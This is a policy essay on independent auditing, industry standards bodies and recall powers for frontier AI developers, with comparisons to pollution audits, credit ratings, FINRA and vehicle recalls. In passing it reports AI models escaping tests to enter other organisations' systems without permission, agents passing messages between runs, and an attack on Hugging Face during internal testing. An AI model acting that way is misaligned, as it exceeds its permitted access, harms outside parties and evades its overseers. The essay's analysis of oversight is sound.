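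The last change did not increase the average payment, which was (0.5 × 52,500) + (0.25 × 40,000) + (0.25 × 35,000) = 45,000. The engineers who repeated the readings could not win business from these plants, because their colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of factory.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system. There, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower figures might have attracted attention. Such false reports were 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, less common at plants under the new system.

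Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had changed the incentives, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system had cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants reduced it most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

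This is unusually good evidence that auditors' incentives affect both their honesty and the behaviour of the companies they audit. It cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Payments for accuracy seem to have helped separately, but that finding does not come from a random comparison. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support one another, because higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat readings alone would do little while plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work.

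Some of this could carry over to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose each developer's auditor. Choosing at random would be harder than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms, because so few organisations can audit AI developers. The body could still draw from a short list of qualified auditors. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests if the developer kept an exact copy of the model and its settings.

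Repeat checks would be less useful for judgements than for measurements. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent experts could disagree about whether a company's plan for stopping a runaway agent is good enough. Paying auditors for accuracy could then encourage them to guess what the second team would think. Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because a regulator could punish polluters, whereas a developer that received a bad audit under a voluntary scheme would have less reason to change.

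### Credit ratings that issuers paid for

Before 2008, credit rating agencies had much the same conflict as Gujarat's auditors, but with far more money at stake. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

The conflict of interest was worst for securities that banks built from thousands of mortgages. A few banks created most of these securities, so a rating agency that lost one client could lose a lot of business. A bank could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. Regulators made high ratings more valuable by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. In 2006, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 per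 cent of them.

The agencies' statistical models were also poor, and many people without any conflict of interest failed to foresee a national fall in house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the conflict itself affected ratings. One found that staff who monitored existing securities at an agency judged them more accurately than colleagues on its client-facing side. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency stood to win more business.

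The US Senate voted in 2010 for a reform similar to the one in Gujarat, in which a public board would have assigned an agency to rate each new security of this type. House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study, and issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies. Any law that rewards AI developers for a good audit would need to deal with this problem, because a certificate that saves a company money makes a lenient auditor more attractive.

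### Auditing the whole AI company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out how independent auditors could check AI developers' claims about safety and security. They want auditors to examine each company as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how its managers make decisions about safety. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would test whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

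Looking at one model alone can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion drawn from treating part of a system as the whole. Suppose an auditor finds that a model almost always refuses to help with cyberattacks. This may be true of the version that customers use, but the company's researchers may have a version without those safeguards, on a poorly protected network. A model that looks dangerous in a laboratory test may be fairly safe if only a few vetted people can use it. A test of a single run could also have missed the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged between runs this summer.

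The first of the four assurance levels corresponds to the best of today's outside assessments, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The most advanced companies should soon reach the second level, where the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on what managers say and assesses risks across the company. The upper two levels are not yet achievable. Labelling audits by level would discourage a company from presenting a week of tests as a full investigation.

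An auditor at a higher level might need to examine a model's internal workings, records of how the company used its computers, and the minutes of safety meetings, and to interview staff in private. To prevent leaks, only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, and only on site. AI systems could also analyse some records and give the auditor only a summary, though the auditor would then need to trust the AI.

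AI companies change too quickly for a single yearly audit to be enough. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically review matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, return after a major release or serious accident, and use software to monitor the fastest changes continuously.

The proposal's independence standards are stricter than most current practice. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms instead of separate deals like those OpenAI negotiated, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers. They also want urgent research on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The Gujarat results suggest that payment deserves more weight than waiting periods, since rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest there.

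The proposal would also create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This new nonprofit body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Until governments require audits, demand could come from insurers and from public agencies that make an audit a condition of buying AI. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain business from it. People without such an interest should help decide how much auditing the law requires, though the contributors' interests are no reason to reject the idea.

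### What the law requires so far

California's SB 53 relies mainly on companies' own promises. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, tests its safeguards and uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes an important change, publish its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also describe the role of any outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any.

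The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about whether the company followed its framework. An auditor can check such a statement against the framework. But the company writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises vague. A $1 million fine is also small for companies with billions in revenue, and unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the law does not require executives to personally certify anything under threat of prison.

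California's lawmakers have considered compulsory audits more than once. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. In 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed instead that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, with a certificate giving the developer some protection in court. If developers could choose among those bodies, they would have the same reason to look for a lenient one as banks had when choosing rating agencies.

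Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, a year after the law's other duties take effect in January 2027, which gives auditors some time to recruit staff and agree on methods.

Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception accounts for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

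US Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills now before Congress, would set up a system of evaluations, but Hashim and colleagues point out that the latest version sets no binding federal safety standards. A verifier would therefore probably have to check companies mainly against their own policies or state laws.

| Measure | Main promise or duty | Outside check | Status |
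|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Optional, but the company must describe any it uses | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Federal system of evaluations | Bill |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls and check them | External auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

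### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The two-page document is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its wording.

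It opens with the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and in a way that earns public trust. The companies then promise four layers of controls and audits. They agreed on dates for these in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, whose chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists the dates, which the table below sets beside the original promises:

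| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. Cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Give a team the authority to check that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and make sure that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December |
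| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the same controls work as intended | Hire by 31 December, with no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and make sure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The passage on hacking responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and then entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

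In the rest of the document, the companies agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices as models improve. They accept that turning the four layers into law may make sense over time, and say they will carry them out whether or not anyone requires it.

The structure resembles Sarbanes-Oxley in some ways, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. But it has no equivalent of the PCAOB and sets no rules on who may serve as an auditor. A company could hire a large accounting firm that knows little about AI, or a small research group that depends on the company for access and income. Anthropic and OpenAI might name evaluators who already work in their offices. An auditor would also be free to sell the company other services, as Andersen did at Enron.

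The auditor also lacks an independent standard. It must judge whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer plans to review 1 per cent of its agents' actions and does so, the auditor could approve the control without asking whether 1 per cent is enough. The timetable adds to the problem, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. A good auditor could use that month to influence the standards, but would then be assessing rules it had helped to write.

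The accord sets no legal penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the company does not have to publish them or send them to the government, so outsiders might never learn of a bad report. State law could fill part of this gap. If a developer wrote its promises under the accord into the safety framework it publishes in California, the attorney general could sue it for breaking them.

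Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Google's Sundar Pichai both signed the accord. Zuckerberg defended it as a start that the whole industry could agree on, not the last step companies would take, and Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls it a step towards self-regulation that is good in many ways, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord also has the advantage of speed, since the companies agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

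Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, takes the opposite view in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), objecting that companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight goes. Basu sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Wheeler's objection is the more important, because many of Gujarat's auditors reported what their clients wanted even though they had a regulator above them and written limits to measure against. The accord's auditors will at first have neither a regulator nor written limits. The companies could answer much of the objection without waiting for Congress by publishing their auditors' contracts and conclusions and letting someone else choose the auditors. They would still need a common standard, which for now they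 intend to develop among themselves.

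## Industry-funded standards bodies under government oversight

The companies that signed the White House Accord intend to develop common safety standards among themselves. American stockbrokers have written many of their own rules since 1939, but a government agency must approve those rules and can overturn punishments for breaking them. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI. By late September, three companies were planning a version without a government agency overseeing it.

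### How FINRA polices brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates about 3,200 brokerage firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. Expulsion therefore puts a firm out of business, which gives FINRA far more power than an ordinary trade association.

FINRA's members pay it fees based mainly on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. Its staff draft rules with advice from committees of brokers, and its board votes on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then publishes most proposals for comment before approving or rejecting them. The SEC usually decides within 45 days but sometimes takes as many as 240. It can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

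FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. If its examiners find a broker who trades constantly in a retired customer's account to earn commissions, the case usually ends in a settlement. If the broker contests the charges, a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry hear the case and can impose a fine, a suspension or a lifetime ban. The broker can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

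### FINRA's record

Using the disciplinary records that FINRA publishes, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of that group found new jobs in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the records, but it left many repeat offenders in business.

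FINRA's penalties may also be too small to deter large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that some big brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA's largest fine, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was about 6 per cent of the firm's 2020 revenue. FINRA can also be slow to use new powers. In the first year that it could label high-risk firms "restricted", it did not label any, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG is not neutral, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases.

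FINRA's worst failure involved Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA credible warnings about the certificates of deposit that Stanford's brokers were selling. FINRA did not investigate at the time, partly because staff doubted that certificates from a foreign bank fell within its authority. An AI standards body with narrow authority could similarly ignore a warning about a contractor or an internal model.

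The Constitution also allows a private body to help regulate other companies only if a government agency has the final say. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a national horse-racing authority because the supervising agency could not modify the authority's rules. Congress gave the agency that power the next month. In 2024, another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court did not rule on Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's officials hold government power without a proper appointment. An AI standards body might likewise have to wait for an agency's approval before banning a dangerous model.

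### Accountants and nuclear operators

Accounting standards show how an industry can pay for rules without writing them. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up an international committee in London to write common standards. Gadinis (2026) recalls in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the committee remained a club for 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001, members of the new board worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

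The United States has a similarly structured board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Since 2002, listed companies have had to pay it a fee, so none can threaten to withhold a donation.

Secure funding has not protected accounting standards bodies from political pressure. In March 2009, members of Congress told the chairman of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) to relax the rules that made banks report falling asset prices, or they would do it themselves. FASB relaxed the rules within weeks. The International Accounting Standards Board had made a similar concession to the European Union in October 2008.

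American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from rival companies inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. INPO tells chief executives how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Companies cooperate partly because each would suffer from another's accident. Federal law makes every reactor owner help pay for damage beyond what a plant's own insurance covers, and another disaster could turn the public against all of them.

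Peer pressure from INPO had little effect on Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, until the regulator stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised its management for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior managers were to blame, and the company's president resigned in early 1988.

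AI developers have some of the same reasons as nuclear operators to watch one another, since a catastrophe at one company would probably bring strict rules for all. But no law makes Google pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes, and no American agency can shut down a careless AI developer as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant. Nuclear operators also sell electricity mostly in different regions, so they can share safety methods without helping a direct competitor.

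### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury version

Mark Thomas, a lawyer, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea in June. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body under federal oversight. Industry would mostly fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

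The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. This would avoid the weaknesses of thresholds based on computing power and exempt start-ups and universities whose models score lower. The body would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details, vet important staff, protect their computers and pay for enough safety research.

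At first, developers could voluntarily submit a model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for skill in cyberattacks and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to bypass safeguards. Government laboratories would help with tests that affect national security. The body would initially develop tests in consultation with the companies and update them perhaps every three months. Later it would write secret tests of its own. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

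The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. But its formal reviews would come shortly before release, so they would miss harm from internal testing, such as that month's attack on Hugging Face. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety evaluations too.

Other executives liked the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks preferred it to direct regulation. Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

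*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and a single American-led body. They disagreed about the government's role. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day. Altman wanted an international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

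Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the story, says the plan was meant to satisfy banks worried about cyberattacks as well as AI companies frustrated by the government's treatment of Fable and OpenAI's models. Both industries would help set the standards. Officials had not decided how to fund the body, what tests it would run or how the SEC would oversee AI companies.

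### What the companies did next

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for cooperation on testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

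*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

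| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Treasury version, July | Companies' plan, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary, then compulsory for US deployment | Not reported | Voluntary |
| Government overseer | SEC | Federal, agency not named | SEC | None |
| Main job | Writes and enforces rules for brokers | Tests frontier models | Vets frontier models | Sets standards and certifies auditors |
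| Power to punish | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | Not reported | Not specified |

Bessent had meanwhile become more critical of the companies. In September, he said the government would not act as their "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In early October, he repeated that they must own the risks they create (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). His concern was reasonable, because a company whose model had passed an official test could blame the testers after a disaster. The White House Accord does not put a public agency in charge of a standards body.

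### Who pays and who gets a vote

An industry-funded AI standards body would depend on the companies it judged, much as rating agencies depended on the banks before 2008. FINRA's main protection against industry influence is a board with 12 public members and 10 from the industry. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that a public majority is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

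One proposal would divide the work of setting standards and evaluating models among separate organisations. People funded entirely from outside the industry would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, which has long experience of classified research, could work with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. In a single agreement, companies would commit to several years of funding and access to their models, including internal ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

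Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would keep one organisation but change who pays. Companies that supply computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten the budget. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year before the body bought any computing power. He doubts that Congress would let a normal agency pay such salaries. Nguyen and colleagues' plan needs less outside money than it might seem, because a fairly small group could write the standards, but they do not say who would provide that money.

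Thomas would also require each new independent board member to win majorities among both the industry members and the existing independent members. Companies would respect the resulting board, but they could block their toughest critics from joining it.

Smaller companies fear that the leaders will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with these laboratories and so has its own interest in objecting, but the laboratories have an obvious interest in rules that are cheap for them and expensive for newcomers.

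Exempting weaker models answers part of this objection. Thomas adds that members should elect the industry's representatives and that the government should decide which companies the rules cover. His plan would do little for Cohere, though. If Cohere built a frontier model, it would have to follow the rules in the United States, but as a foreign company it could not vote on them.

Companies can also influence which dangers get attention. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Under Google's plan, the new body would handle only threats to national security and public safety, and other laws would cover matters such as jobs and privacy. A narrow remit makes sense for a body that must hire experts on pathogens and hacking, but people with other concerns may not trust it.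 Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest groups and protect funding for studies of privacy and other rights.

### Antitrust limits on safety cooperation

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and citing safety does not necessarily excuse such agreements. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

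Under antitrust law, companies may usually agree on technical standards if the process is fair. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later upheld a damages award against one of the steel companies. A private AI body would face a similar risk if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic outvoted a competitor that published its models' weights.

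On 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, but a standards body's minutes, votes and written rules would be stronger evidence. A shared test for biological weapons skills would be fairly easy to defend in court. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis's body could organise, would be much riskier because it resembles an agreement to limit production.

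Government oversight offers some protection from antitrust suits. In 1963, the Supreme Court let brokers sue the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off their wire connections to its members without a hearing, partly because the SEC could not review the exchange's decision. In 2007, the Court rejected an antitrust case about share sales because the SEC already supervised the conduct. The three AI companies may have given up one of their best defences by going ahead without a government overseer.

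Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Thomas wants Congress to create an exemption. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and shield them from antitrust claims. Such an agreement would bring a federal official back into the process.

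### Secrecy, foreign governments and weak tests

Google's plan would let a company respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and the auditor would then send the report confidentially to the standards body. INPO also keeps its grades secret, which helps operators be frank, but the public can read the nuclear regulator's own inspection reports. If confidential audits were the only detailed examination of AI companies, customers and governments might never learn that a company had done badly.

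Full publication would also be dangerous, because a report on how well a model designs pathogens could help someone use it to design them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, sharing detailed findings with the developer in confidence, and classifying the most dangerous details. They want these categories settled before the first alarming result, since officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. A body with early access to every leading model would also be among the world's most attractive targets for spies.

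Other countries may not accept the verdicts of an American standards body. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before relying on one funded by American companies, and would give allied governments seats on it from the start. Google hopes countries will agree to recognise one another's tests. Kahn points out that many drug regulators already rely heavily on the FDA's decisions, but the FDA is a public agency with a long record. A rule about access to the American market also would not stop another country from building a dangerous model for its own army.

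There is no settled method yet for measuring how dangerous a model is, and a respected body's endorsement could make weak tests seem more reliable than they are. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and state openly that its early evaluations are provisional. Google would similarly begin with yearly audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and add tests against common technical standards later. This order is sensible, but companies would still set their own rules during the first stage.

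### Trump v. Slaughter and the case for a private board

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong, and she sued. In June 2026, the court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas concludes that presidents can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, and Gadinis treats the Federal Reserve as the only exception.

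The decision weakens the argument for giving AI oversight to an independent agency such as the SEC, because any agency's leaders could now lose their jobs for restricting a company the president favours or refusing to restrict one he dislikes. Thomas therefore proposes choosing the supervising agency for its expertise and suggests building on the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Independence would come from the standards body's private board. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. The agency could change the board's rules only on certain subjects and would have to give written reasons, and a court could review the changes.

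A private board may be less secure than Thomas hopes. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, as a private nonprofit, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021 and pushed out his successor in 2025, each time within months of a new president taking office. An AI board could be vulnerable to the same argument if Congress named its first members, which is one of Thomas's suggestions. A board that companies founded themselves, as brokers did, would be safer from the president but closer to the industry.

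Gadinis wants less government involvement than Thomas does. He argues that companies have already built much of what a regulator would demand, and that the EU's AI Act largely copied their methods. Microsoft, for instance, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. He thinks AI governance still lacks an independent board to write a standard and outside auditors to check that companies follow it. He does not think internal structures are enough, since OpenAI's nonprofit board failed when it tried to control its chief executive.

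His example also shows why public authority is necessary. The accountants' club reformed itself only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules, and companies follow accounting standards because governments require them to. Without a similar requirement, a developer that disliked an AI board's standard could leave. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or current proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and calls for an enforceable federal framework. After *Slaughter*, however, a president could pressure the officials who enforce that framework.

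An independent board could write the standard and legislatures could give it legal force, as they do for accounting. States could act before Congress does. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they take account of recognised standards and industry best practice. A state could go further and require compliance with the board's standard. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general who enforces it, although Congress could override the state law.

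## Incident reports, recalls and withdrawal from use

Some dangerous products pass every test and audit, so product safety law also covers what happens after a sale. Companies must report faults, and regulators can make them repair or withdraw a product. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union all impose a similar duty to report, but only the European law lets a regulator order a withdrawal.

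### From defect report to repair

An American company that sells household products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a defect could cause substantial harm. If it is unsure, it can usually investigate for up to ten working days first. Most recalls are voluntary, because the commission normally has to hold a hearing before it can order one. When Peloton reported a problem with its Tread+ treadmill in 2021, it already knew of more than 150 cases in which the machine had pulled people, pets or objects underneath, and a child had died. Peloton resisted a recall for weeks and later paid a $19 million penalty, mainly for reporting late.

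A car maker has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) once it decides that a vehicle has a safety defect. It must then write to the owners, fix the fault for free and report to NHTSA each quarter how many vehicles it has repaired. These duties also cover software faults, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*.

NHTSA also looks for defects itself and can order a recall if the maker refuses. Its staff read every complaint, and NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls* explains that they don't need a minimum number to investigate. They can still miss a pattern. In 2007, they considered investigating why airbags were failing in some General Motors cars and decided against it. The cause was a faulty ignition switch, which GM eventually linked to 124 deaths. GM recalled the cars in 2014, about a decade after its engineers first came across the problem.

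Owners also have to respond to a recall, and roughly a quarter of recalled cars never get the repair. GAO (2011) recommended printing "urgent" in large type on recall letters, and NHTSA changed its requirements.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns all its cars and can update their software itself. Its recalls are therefore a good guide to recalling an AI model that runs on its developer's computers.

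| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early | Software update, finished before the recall |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed down for deep water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars could drive, while Waymo worked on a final fix |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered construction zones at speed | Software update and new operating procedures |
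| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway trips; no final fix by the end of the month |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not always respond properly to hand signals | Software update, finished before the recall |

The school bus fault came from an August 2025 update to how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a bus began to register wrongly that they were blocking it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company had updated every affected car by 17 November. However, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after that. NHTSA is now reviewing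 whether the fix was adequate.

Waymo's freeway repair also failed to prevent further incidents. Its cars drove into construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving, wrote new software and installed it on every driverless car by 29 June. But Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that nobody was hurt in these incidents.

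Waymo could prove that every car had the new software, but not that the software worked. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, since retraining a model against one bad behaviour may leave similar behaviour unchanged. Restricting what the system may do is a safer first step because nobody has to understand the fault to do it. A regulator could keep the restriction in place until outsiders had tested the repair.

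Waymo's flood recall is a useful precedent for acting early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a single incident on 20 April, in which an empty car detected deep water and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its fleet that day and decided on a recall four days later.

### What drug trials miss

Even a large drug trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial gives it to 3,000 people without seeing a single case is:

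(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74 per cent

If two million people then take the drug, it will harm about 200 of them. Drug companies must therefore report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, and doctors and patients can send reports too.

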